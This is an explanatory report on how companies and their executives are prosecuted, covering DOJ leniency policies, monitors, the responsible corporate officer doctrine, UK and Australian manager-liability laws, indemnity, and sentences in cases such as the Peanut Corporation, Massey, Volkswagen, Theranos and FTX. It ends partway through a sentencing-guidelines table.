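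A&O Shearman reports that in one early case, prosecutors spared an optometry business that paid $1 million to victims of health-care fraud, but obtained a seven-count indictment against its founder. Prosecutors used the second option in a case announced in October 2026. Extreme Networks, a technology company, had made illegal sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer and confessed only when a news outlet was about to publish the story. Sidley's *Better Late Than Never* reports that prosecutors considered this too late for complete leniency but gave the company a non-prosecution agreement, under which it forfeited about $488,000 and paid a fine of the same size.

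Companies that hide their crimes can expect less leniency. The Justice Department's new National Fraud Enforcement Division told its prosecutors in October 2026 to give "great weight" to ten factors in corporate cases. The law firm Sidley's list of them includes management involvement, concealment from agencies or auditors, misconduct lasting at least three years, and harm to at least 25 victims or losses of at least $25 million. The directive applies to fraud, so it would not directly cover a company that caused a disaster without deceiving anyone.

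According to Tonolli, the Criminal Division's Fraud Section indicted three companies in 2025, its first corporate indictments in 15 years, and imposed no monitor in any of the cases it settled. One of the three was the voting-technology company Smartmatic. JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review* reports that the section's 15 corporate cases that year included only two guilty pleas.

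### How Purdue's business outlived Purdue

Purdue Pharma disappeared after pleading guilty, but mainly because of the bankruptcy it had entered more than a year before the plea. In an earlier case, in 2007, its affiliate Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risks of OxyContin. Purdue Pharma avoided conviction and kept selling the drug to federal health programmes.

Bankruptcy stopped most of the lawsuits while the company, its creditors and the Sackler family negotiated. Their first plan would have protected the Sacklers even from lawsuits by victims who had not agreed to it. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that bankruptcy law did not allow this. In November 2025, a judge approved a new plan under which people who refused to release their claims against the Sacklers could still sue them.

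The new plan kept Purdue's medicines on sale through its successor, Knoa Pharma. Closing the factories would have made the company worth less to the states and victims it owed, and patients would have had to find other suppliers. With the Sacklers gone and opioid promotion banned, the plan did more than any fine to stop aggressive selling without destroying a working business, though victims who wanted the company punished could see it as a change of name.

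### Monitors, probation and new ownership

A government can also try to reform a convicted company without dissolving it, by having an independent monitor oversee it. The company pays the monitor, usually a lawyer or other specialist, but the monitor reports to the authorities. The monitor interviews staff, tests the company's controls and recommends changes, typically for two or three years. Companies object to the cost, which they cannot fully control, and critics worry that monitors who want more such work will avoid offending the companies that pay for it.

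Monitoring has become less common. Gibson Dunn found that 39% of the 2025 agreements and decisions not to prosecute with available data required monitoring, down from 69% in 2021. Those figures include companies that only report on themselves. The Justice Department narrowed its use of independent monitors in May 2025 and ended several appointments early.

A judge can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years. The judge can order it to set up a compliance programme, open its records to inspection or publicise its crime, and can impose a harsher sentence if it disobeys.

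Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, shows the limits of convicting a large company. In 2016 a jury convicted it of pipeline-safety crimes and obstruction after a gas explosion killed eight people. A judge imposed a $3 million fine, five years' probation and a monitor. During that probation, PG&E's power lines started the 2018 Camp Fire, and in 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Huge wildfire claims had pushed it into bankruptcy in 2019, but it recovered and still supplies gas and electricity to millions of people. When the probation ended in 2022, the supervising judge, William Alsup, wrote that he had failed to rehabilitate the company.

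Fines can also be designed to do less harm to employees. Coffee (2022), a law professor, discusses an "equity fine", which a company pays in new shares instead of cash. If a company with 90 million shares issued another 10 million to a fund for victims, the fund would own a tenth of the company. The existing shareholders would bear the loss, and the company would keep its cash for wages and safety work. But the fund's payout would depend on the share price, so victims would receive less if the company did badly.

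*Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, a Texas Law Review article, proposes changing the company's legal purpose. If a state convicted a company of a crime that caused serious public harm, or reached a plea or deferred prosecution agreement with it, the company would have to do all its business in that state through a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider other people's interests as well as shareholders' profits. The corporation's charter would contain commitments tailored to the crime. For example, a carmaker that had exaggerated the safety of its vehicles might have to publish incident data and meet stricter testing standards than federal law requires.

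The article presents this as a middle course between fines, which companies can treat as a business cost, and dissolution, which destroys jobs. It cites the plan for Purdue's successor as a model. But Purdue's old owners lost the business, while under this proposal the parent company would still own the subsidiary and would probably still design its products and set its budget. Directors chosen by the parent would have little reason to enforce the new purpose against it. To address this, the article would give the state's attorney general specific rights and appoint independent monitors, so the proposal would depend heavily on officials being willing to watch the company for years.

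## How an executive becomes personally guilty

Prosecutors can convict an executive personally in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the executive must have known. An executive who ordered the crime is the easiest to convict. One who says that nobody told them about the wrongdoing is usually much harder to convict, although a few American public-safety laws allow a conviction even if that is true.

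### Ordering, helping and agreeing

In the earlier example, an engineer told a regulator that her company's drug-pump software had passed tests she never finished. If the chief executive wrote the false report herself, she is guilty like anyone else. If she told the head of the medical division to get it written, she is just as guilty, because federal law punishes people who order, encourage or help with a crime as if they had committed it. To be guilty in this way, she must have known about the crime in advance and meant it to succeed. Sitting silently in a meeting where others planned the lie would not normally be enough.

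Prosecutors can also charge conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime. Under the general federal conspiracy statute, at least one member must also take a step towards carrying out the agreement, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The planned crime does not have to succeed. Conspirators can also be guilty of foreseeable crimes that other members commit to further the plan. This makes the charge useful against executives, who rarely prepare documents themselves.

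These charges depend on evidence of what the executive knew. After salmonella in the Peanut Corporation of America's products killed nine people, a jury convicted Stewart Parnell, who ran the company, and his brother Michael, a broker. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, by a lawyer who sues food companies, attributes the convictions to emails in which the brothers discussed shipping products they knew had tested positive. Two plant managers had pleaded guilty and testified.

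### Wilful blindness and false certificates

American courts treat deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness, as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test criminal courts also use. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In that case, a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

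The software company's chief executive would meet this standard if she strongly suspected that the tests were unfinished and told her staff to keep test results out of her briefings. Merely being careless and never asking would not be enough. Bernard Ebbers, who led WorldCom, said he had not known about its accounting fraud. The trial judge told the jury that it could treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, and an appeals court upheld both the instruction and Ebbers's conviction.

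Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it harder for executives to distance themselves from their company's accounts. It requires both the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports. Each risks prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a knowing violation or $5 million for a wilful one.

A signature proves who took responsibility for a report, but not what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of his former finance chiefs testified against him, but the jury acquitted him in 2005. Section 906 of the Act covers only financial reports by companies that file with the SEC, so it would not apply to a false safety report.

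### Causing a death

An executive can be guilty of manslaughter without wanting or expecting anyone to die. For gross negligence manslaughter in England, prosecutors must prove that the executive personally owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death. They must also prove that there was an obvious and serious risk of death, and that the conduct was bad enough to count as criminal. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

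In 1993, four teenagers drowned in Lyme Bay, off southern England, on a canoe trip organised by an activity centre that Peter Kite ran. Two instructors had resigned the year before and warned him in writing about safety. Because the business was small, their warning went straight to the person in charge. A jury convicted both Kite and his company in 1994.

American states usually require recklessness for manslaughter and criminal negligence for a lesser homicide offence. Either charge can fail if prosecutors can't prove that the defendant's conduct caused the death. In 1976 an explosion killed six workers at a chewing-gum factory in New York. The company's insurer had warned about explosive dust, and prosecutors charged the company and several managers. New York's highest court threw out the charges in 1980 because there was too little evidence that the defendants could have foreseen what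 set off the explosion. An executive who knew that a product or workplace was dangerous may therefore not be guilty if the accident happened in a way nobody expected.

Under a federal law on deaths at sea, a captain can be guilty through simple negligence, but an executive of the company that owns the ship must have "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the failure that led to the death. Both face up to ten years in prison.

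### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American food and drug law takes the opposite approach. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to ship food, drugs or medical devices that are adulterated (for example, contaminated) or misbranded (for example, misleadingly labelled). The basic offence requires no guilty state of mind, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine extends it to managers who had the power to prevent the violation.

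The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich*, a 1943 U.S. Supreme Court case. Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, of shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, but could not reach a verdict on the company. An appeals court reversed his conviction because it thought the law applied only to the company.

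The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that everyone with "a responsible share" in an illegal shipment commits the offence. He reasoned that Congress had placed the risk of mistakes on people who could at least find out about the rules, because customers could not protect themselves. He refused to define which employees have a responsible share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy objected that guilt is personal, that nobody had shown Dotterweich knew of the shipments, and that the statute never mentioned corporate officers.

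The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger business in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In late 1971, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to Park. He asked the company's vice president for legal affairs about it, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but they still found food that rodents had contaminated.

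Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He testified that he could have done nothing more constructive than rely on his staff. Prosecutors then showed that the FDA had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where largely the same people were responsible for sanitation. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three.

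After *Park*, prosecutors must prove three things beyond reasonable doubt:

- someone at the company violated the Act;
- the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly;
- the defendant failed to do so.

A manager can argue in defense that they were "powerless" to prevent the violation, but they must produce some evidence of this. Prosecutors must then disprove it. A chief executive would rarely succeed with this defense, because the Court expects "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" from people who run such businesses. A quality manager whose board had refused to pay for repairs would have a better argument.

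The maximum for an individual is one year in prison and a fine of $100,000, or $250,000 if someone died. The offence becomes a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, if the defendant has a previous conviction under the Act or intended to defraud or mislead. As Marler Blog notes, the number of people who fell ill does not determine whether the crime is a felony.

The Clean Water Act and Clean Air Act also list responsible corporate officers among the people who can commit offences, but most of those offences require proof of negligence or knowledge. Courts have been reluctant to accept a job title in place of that proof. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a waste company's president under another pollution law, because the jury might have inferred from his position alone that he knew about an illegal shipment.

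The doctrine does not apply to industry generally. The chief executive in the example could be at risk because software that controls drug pumps can be a medical device. An executive whose company sold an ordinary chatbot would not be at risk unless another statute created a similar offence.

### Prison without knowledge

Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit considered whether an executive could. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the hens and barns had found salmonella increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before a federal rule required testing in July 2010. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the company's eggs made about 56,000 people ill that year. Inspectors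 found rodents throughout the site and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

The company pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector, selling misbranded eggs with intent to defraud, and selling adulterated eggs. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour, and prosecutors accepted that neither had known that the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge gave each of them three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

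On appeal, the DeCosters argued that the Constitution forbids any prison term for a crime that requires no guilty mind. They lost by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that they were being punished for their own failures and that a short sentence for this kind of offence did not require proof of knowledge. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed only because they had been negligent. He read *Park* as requiring negligence, and thought that jailing a manager only for what a subordinate did would raise serious constitutional doubts. Judge Arlen Beam dissented, calling the DeCosters' conduct almost entirely blameless.

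An executive can therefore go to prison under this ruling without knowing of the violation, at least if they were negligent. Marler Blog accurately says the ruling lets executives go to prison for a crime that requires no knowledge or intent, but it leaves out the negligence. The court did not decide whether a manager who took reasonable care can be imprisoned. Government lawyers made the same point in a brief opposing a rehearing, which the FDA Law Blog published. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

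Business groups still object. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues on its *United States v. DeCoster* page that due process rules out prison for strict-liability offences, even if courts may impose fines. Defenders of the rule reply that contaminated food can hurt thousands of people who could not have checked it, and that proving what a distant executive knew is often impossible. Requiring negligence, as Gruender did, answers much of the objection because it would protect careful managers. But in this case the sentencing judge, not a jury, found negligence on the balance of probabilities. The DeCosters had agreed to that procedure, and a defendant who had not might have a stronger appeal.

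Prosecutors have used the doctrine sparingly. *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) argues for more legal protection for executives but describes the Justice Department's approach as cautious. Many defendants had been close to the misconduct. Executives of the medical-device company Synthes, for example, pleaded guilty without admitting that they had knowingly broken the law. But Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011) reports that the government accused the company of trying to cover up an illegal product test. The brothers Eric and Ryan Jensen are a clearer example of guilt without knowledge. Their melons killed 33 people in 2011, and prosecutors offered no evidence that the brothers knew of the contamination.

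### The 2025 order against strict liability

President Trump made such cases less likely on 9 May 2025, when he signed an order on crimes created by federal regulations. *Executive Order 14294* (Federal Register, 2025) says prosecutors should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful, and agencies should consider civil penalties for strict-liability offences. It also required agencies to publish lists of their regulatory crimes, and it strongly discourages prosecuting any crime not listed. The order exempts immigration, national security and defence.

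It is unclear whether the order covers the food and drug misdemeanour. Marler Blog points out that the order applies to regulations, whereas Congress created this offence by statute. But the health department (HHS, 2026) listed 14 FDA offences under the order, seven of them strict liability, and promised to consider alternatives to strict-liability prosecutions. Officials may therefore apply the policy to the misdemeanour even if the order does not require it.

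Lawyers disagree about the order's likely effect. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026), it could significantly reduce food and drug prosecutions if officials follow it as written. McGuireWoods (2025) suggests that prosecutors might charge felonies in cases they would once have settled as misdemeanours. Prosecutors still use the misdemeanour, at least against companies. Abuelito Cheese, a New Jersey cheese maker, pleaded guilty to it in May 2026 after a fatal listeria outbreak. Defendants cannot enforce the order in court, and a later president could revoke it. The offence and its one-year maximum sentence are still law, so an executive who relies on the order is relying on current policy.

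### Laws that name managers

British and Australian legislators have more often written managers' liability into statutes. The table lists what a manager must have done wrong to be liable under each law.

| Law | The manager's failure | What else must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK "consent, connivance or neglect" clauses | Agreeing to the company's offence, knowingly letting it happen, or neglecting a duty to prevent it | The company committed the offence |
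| UK bank-failure offence (2013) | Taking, agreeing to or failing to stop a decision despite knowing that it might make the bank fail, with conduct far below what could reasonably be expected | The decision made the bank fail |
| Workplace manslaughter in Victoria, Australia | Negligent conduct that breaches the company's safety duty | The conduct caused a death |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 110 | Not taking all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence | The company ignored, misled or obstructed a demand for information from the regulator, Ofcom |
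| UK Online Safety Act, sections 138 and 202 | Consent, connivance or neglect | The company disobeyed an Ofcom decision on child safety without a reasonable excuse |

Many British statutes make a director guilty of the company's offence if it happened with the director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect. Under the main health and safety law, a director convicted this way can go to prison for up to two years. Neglect comes closest to the American doctrine, since the director need not have known of the offence, but prosecutors must prove that the director should have acted. Some statutes, such as the Bribery Act, cover only consent and connivance. An executive cannot be guilty of the company's offence of failing to prevent fraud.

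Parliament created the bank-failure offence after the 2008 financial crisis. Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, says it is meant for circumstances like those that led to the failures of Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS. The offence has been in force since 7 March 2016 and carries up to seven years in prison, under the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, Section 36*. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with it.

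City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called the offence an unworkable "paper tiger" on the day it took effect. The criticism seems fair so far. Few British banks have failed since, and prosecutors would have to prove that a particular decision caused the failure, that the manager knew the risk at the time, and that taking it was far worse than poor judgment. A reckless decision that nearly ruins a bank is not an offence under section 36 if the bank survives.

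Several Australian governments have passed workplace manslaughter laws. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) recalls leading the introduction of offences that carry up to 25 years in prison for company officers. That is the maximum in Victoria, where negligence means falling far short of reasonable care and creating a high risk of death or serious injury. In 2024, the state's first workplace manslaughter conviction went to a small stonemasonry company whose director was driving a forklift when it tipped over and killed a worker. Such cases, like corporate manslaughter cases in Britain, are easier to prove when the boss was at the scene.

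The Online Safety Act deals with the problem of finding a responsible person by letting Ofcom require a company to name one. If the company then fails to supply information, lies, or destroys records, the named manager is guilty under the *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 110* unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager also has a defence if they did not know the company had named them.

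But the *Online Safety Act 2023* does not let Ofcom fine the company and also have the named manager prosecuted under section 110 for the same failure. Ofcom has chosen fines in several cases. It fined a file-sharing service £20,000 in December 2025 for ignoring an information request (Kingsley Napley, 2026) and the pornography site Xgroovy £30,000 in September 2026 for a late reply (Reed Smith, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*). A fine is quicker than a prosecution and needs less proof, so managers may seldom be prosecuted.

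Executives have an extra stage of protection when a company breaches the safety rules themselves. Section 138 makes it an offence to disobey Ofcom after it has found a breach and told the company what to do, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison (*Confirmation decisions*, 2024). Running a service that is dangerous for children is not an offence under this section. Executives therefore get a clear warning, and they cannot be punished under the section for harm that happened before that warning.

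### Why large organisations make proof hard

Prosecutors can sometimes use collective knowledge against a company, but not against a person. In the software company, the engineer knows that the tests are unfinished, a lawyer knows that the regulator requires them, and the chief executive knows only that the product is due on Friday. To prove that she knew of the lie, prosecutors must show that someone told her the rest or that she took steps to avoid hearing it.

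Reports also lose much of their detail as they move up the company. An engineer's test log may become one line in a department's weekly summary and then a green mark on a slide for the board. Executives often hear bad news by telephone or in meetings without minutes. Even an email in the chief executive's inbox does not prove that she read it. Prosecutors therefore often start with junior employees and offer them leniency in exchange for evidence about their superiors, as they did with the peanut company's plant managers. Defence lawyers can then tell the jury that those witnesses are lying to save themselves.

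Delegation is a defence to many charges, because nobody can personally check every warehouse or test. The defence becomes weaker once an executive learns that the delegated work is not being done properly. The 1970 letter to Park badly damaged his defence because it showed that he had reason to doubt the people he was relying on.

An executive who gave a lawyer all the relevant facts and honestly followed the advice can also argue that they did not intend to break the law. They usually have to disclose the advice to use this defence. It does not work against an offence that requires no intent. Park, for example, was convicted even though he had consulted his legal vice president.

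Prosecutors can fall back on strict-liability offences when they cannot prove that an executive knew of the wrongdoing. They charged Paul Kruse, the former president of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, with seven felonies for allegedly hiding what the company knew about a listeria outbreak. His 2022 trial ended without a verdict, with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquittal. In 2023 prosecutors dropped the felonies and he pleaded guilty to one strict-liability misdemeanour, Marler Blog reports. Critics could say this punished a man whom prosecutors had failed to prove dishonest. Supporters could answer that he had been in charge of a company that sold contaminated food, which is all the misdemeanour requires.

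### Indemnity and insurance

Companies usually promise to cover their executives' legal costs (indemnity). Delaware law lets a company pay an executive's legal fees, settlements and even criminal fines if the executive acted in good faith, reasonably believed they were not harming the company's interests, and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. A guilty plea does not automatically prevent payment, so a company could sometimes reimburse a manager whose only crime was failing to prevent a violation they knew nothing about. If the executive wins the case, the company must pay for the defence.

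A company can also pay the executive's lawyers as the case goes along, if the executive promises to repay the money should he or she turn out not to qualify. This is often the most valuable part of the arrangement, since a long fraud trial can cost millions. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that federal prosecutors had violated the right to counsel of former KPMG employees by pressing the accounting firm to stop paying their lawyers, and it upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 people.

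Other laws are stricter. American companies cannot pay their employees' fines for bribing foreign officials. A British company cannot pay a director's criminal fine, or the cost of defending a case that ends in conviction, although it can lend the director money for the defence while the case is under way.

Directors' and officers' insurance typically pays for an executive's defence until a final judgment establishes that they committed a deliberate crime or fraud. The insurer may then stop paying and ask for its money back. Policies generally exclude criminal fines, and New South Wales has banned insurance against workplace-safety fines since 2020. Neither a company nor an insurer can serve a prison sentence for an executive, which is one reason executives may fear a few months in jail more than a large fine.

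An indemnity also depends on the company being able to pay. If the company runs out of money or a court dissolves it, a former executive who is still awaiting trial may have to claim as an unsecured creditor and recover only part of the legal bill. Many directors' and officers' insurance policies include separate cover, known as Side A, which pays executives directly when their company cannot.

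## What prosecuted executives have received

American prosecutors usually settle with a large company without charging anyone who worked there. Among the executives they do convict, those convicted of fraud have received by far the longest prison terms, even in cases where customers died. In the best-known cases, executives convicted only of breaking safety rules received a year or less.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

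Brandon Garrett, the law professor whose database Markoff used, also studied companies' settlements with the Justice Department between 2001 and 2014. He found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the deferred and non-prosecution agreements, according to the University of Virginia. Most of those charged were middle managers, and many avoided prison.

The figure is old and leaves out companies that pleaded guilty. It also doesn't prove that prosecutors were lenient in the other two-thirds, because in some of those cases no single person may have known enough to be guilty. The campaign group Public Citizen wants more executives charged, but its *Corporate Prosecution Doldrums* (2023) concedes that prosecuting individuals does not always work. In 2022, for example, a jury acquitted the only Boeing employee charged over the 737 MAX.

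White-collar prosecutions of every kind have fallen for most of the past 15 years. The main source is TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains Justice Department case records. It counted more than 10,000 prosecutions in the 2011 fiscal year. Convictions halved from 8,567 that year to 4,292 in 2024, according to a TRAC report that Punjab Outlook reprinted as *Historically Low Prosecution of White-Collar Crime Continued in FY 2024*. Wiggins and Palma (2026), in *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do*, reported that 2025 had fewer prosecutions than any year since at least 1986.

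The fall continued in 2026. Prosecutors brought 2,008 cases in the six months to March, about half the rate of 20 years earlier, according to The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026). TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* reports another 428 in June, 18% fewer than in June 2025.

Few of these defendants run companies. TRAC explains that the category includes identity theft, tax fraud and cheating on federal benefits. But a narrower count also shows a decline. *Trends in White Collar Crime 2025* (2026), from the economic consultancy Brattle, found 51 financial-fraud prosecutions in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 73.

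Part of the recent fall reflects a change of priorities. *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026) reports that investigations of tax schemes dropped 63% in 2025 as the Trump administration moved agents to immigration work. Heath and Lynch of Reuters counted about 160 government lawyers appearing in tax prosecutions in most of 2025, down from about 420 in the same months of 2024. But prosecutions had already been falling for more than a decade, under presidents of both parties.

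Sentences are also usually shorter than those in the famous cases. The average federal sentence for theft and fraud was around two years in the early 2020s, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The executives in the table below are exceptions, and most became well known partly because of the scale of the harm.

| Executive | Convicted of | Evidence of knowledge | Deaths | Sentence | Time served |
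|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart Parnell, peanut company | Fraud, conspiracy, food offences, obstruction | Emails; two plant managers | 9 | 28 years | Began in September 2015; about 24 years with full credit for good conduct |
| Don Blankenship, coal company | Conspiracy to break mine-safety rules | Memos, recorded calls, a subordinate | 29 | 1 year | About a year, until May 2017 |
| Oliver Schmidt, Volkswagen | Conspiracy and a Clean Air Act offence | Guilty plea | None charged | 7 years | About 4 years |
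| Jens Hadler, Volkswagen | Fraud | Judges placed him at the centre of events | None charged | 4½ years | Under appeal |
| Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos | Fraud on investors | Altered reports; former staff | None charged | 11¼ years | Began in May 2023; halfway house due in August 2027 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX | Fraud on customers, investors and lenders | Three close colleagues | None | 25 years | In custody since August 2023 |

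### Contaminated peanuts and a mine explosion

Parnell's company sent food manufacturers certificates stating that its peanut products had passed laboratory tests. Some had failed, and the company had not tested others. When an employee told Parnell in 2007 that the results for one shipment were late, he emailed back, "just ship it." Salmonella from his factories made more than 700 people ill in 2008 and 2009, in addition to the nine who died.

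Prosecutors charged him with defrauding the manufacturers that bought his peanuts, not with killing anyone, so they had to prove that he lied but not that a particular jar caused a particular death. A jury convicted him of dozens of felonies in 2014. His brother Michael received 20 years, and the two plant managers who testified against them received six years and three years.

Blankenship ran Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. An explosion of gas and coal dust killed 29 miners there in April 2010. Alpha Natural Resources then bought Massey and agreed to pay $209 million in fines, compensation and safety spending. In return, prosecutors did not charge the company. Systemic Justice's *Deferred and Non-Prosecution Agreements* describes that sum as tiny compared with Massey's annual revenue of $4.29 billion.

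The case against Blankenship rested on how closely he had managed the mine. He received production figures from it every half hour and pressed managers to put coal output first. He had also recorded many of his own phone calls, and prosecutors played recordings to the jury. The head of the subsidiary that ran the mine testified under a promise of immunity. Blankenship's lawyers argued that he had pushed for better safety and that breaches of the rules are common in coal mining.

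In December 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of Massey Energy, of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety rules, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. It acquitted him of felony charges that he had lied to investors and the SEC about Massey's safety record after the 2010 Upper Big Branch mine explosion. He could have faced 30 years in prison if convicted on every charge. The judge sentenced him to the full year and fined him $250,000.

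Three of his subordinates received longer sentences than he did. The mine's security chief got three years for lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed, and its superintendent got 21 months for conspiring to obstruct inspectors. The president of another Massey subsidiary got 42 months for similar conduct. Their crimes were felonies because they had deceived or obstructed the government, while breaking mine safety rules was only a misdemeanour.

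### Volkswagen's managers in two countries

James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, helped develop the software that cheated emissions tests. He pleaded guilty in the United States and cooperated with prosecutors, and in August 2017 he received 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, according to DW's *VW exec receives seven-year prison sentence*.

Schmidt, who managed Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, received 84 months that December. Canadian Manufacturing's *Volkswagen senior manager gets 7-year sentence for emissions cover up* reports that the company sent him to meet suspicious California regulators in 2015, and that he did not tell them about the software. He later misled American investigators and destroyed documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison* describes his crime as taking part in the scheme to sell the cars.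 He received twice as long for hiding the software as Liang did for helping to create it, though Liang's cooperation explains some of the difference.

Schmidt was in an American prison only because he had gone on holiday to Florida, where FBI agents arrested him in January 2017. Germany's constitution forbids the extradition of German citizens to countries outside the European Union, except to an international court. American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he has stayed in Germany. Schmidt returned to Germany under a prisoner transfer in 2020 and went free in January 2021.

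German courts have moved much more slowly. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the scheme cost drivers €2.1 billion. Hadler, who had led diesel engine development, received a longer term than prosecutors had requested. Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, received two years and seven months, and the other two managers received suspended sentences.

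All four convictions are still under appeal. *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the last of the large fraud trials opened on 24 November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke. Prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop production and sales. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearings until December 2028.

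Winterkorn may never face a verdict. His trial began in September 2024 and stopped within weeks, after he had an accident. *VW-Dieselskandal* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the court has since suspended the case because he is unfit to stand trial, and that nobody knows whether it will resume. He denies any criminal responsibility.

The most senior person convicted by May 2025 was Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. He received a suspended sentence and a fine in 2023 after confessing. Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025) quotes the car-industry analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer as saying that the affair had ended for the time being "with scapegoats". The people who received prison terms did rank below those who ran the company, though the remark is harsh on the court, which cannot try a defendant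 who is too ill to attend.

Nobody was charged with homicide. Researchers in the United States estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from Volkswagen's cars would cause about 60 early deaths there, but such an estimate cannot identify the people who died. Prosecutors could prove false statements and the price buyers had paid, and they based their cases on those.

### Holmes and Bankman-Fried

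Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its machines could run only a few of these tests, and some patients received seriously wrong results. Prosecutors therefore charged her with defrauding investors and patients.

In January 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes on four counts involving investors and acquitted her on those involving patients. She had dealt with investors directly, and admitted at trial that she had added drug companies' logos to reports she sent them. Her link to patients was less direct, since they had mostly relied on advertising and their doctors. A separate jury convicted Theranos's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, of defrauding patients as well, and he received almost 13 years. Prosecutors could therefore prove the charge, but adding patients as victims increased the sentence by less than two years.

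Elizabeth Holmes had almost six years of her sentence left in January 2026, according to *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (ABC News, 2026). That September, *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House* (Lindsay, 2026) and *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) reported that she would move to a halfway house in August 2027. By then she would have spent a little over four years in prison. People in halfway houses are still serving their sentences, but they can usually leave to work.

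Bankman-Fried took billions of dollars that customers had deposited with his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and used the money to repay his trading firm's debts, make investments, buy property and fund political donations. Customers lost about $8 billion when FTX collapsed in 2022, far more than the roughly $1.7 billion that investors lost. At his sentencing in March 2024, the judge found that he had lied in his testimony and tried to influence a witness.

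An appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction and 25-year sentence in June 2026 and refused him a new trial (McGreevy, 2026, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*). He had applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*), but the kind he requested normally applies only after a sentence has ended (Hoffman, 2026, *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn ‘Captain Ahab’ Judge*).

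### Why fraud brings longer sentences

Parnell's sentence is longer than Bankman-Fried's, so endangering the public does not always bring a shorter term than deceiving investors. The larger difference in sentences is between fraud of any kind and safety offences without fraud. The DeCosters, whose eggs made tens of thousands of people ill, received three months because they had pleaded guilty to an offence that does not require deception.

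Much of the difference comes from the federal sentencing guidelines. A judge begins with a number for the crime, called the offence level, and adds to it for aggravating facts. The final level gives a recommended range of months in prison. For fraud, the most important addition is for the amount victims lost. The table shows the results for a defendant with no criminal record under the guidelines in force when Bankman-Fried was sentenced, ignoring other adjustments.

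| Crime | Offence level | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Food-safety offence without fraud | 6 | 0 to 6 months |
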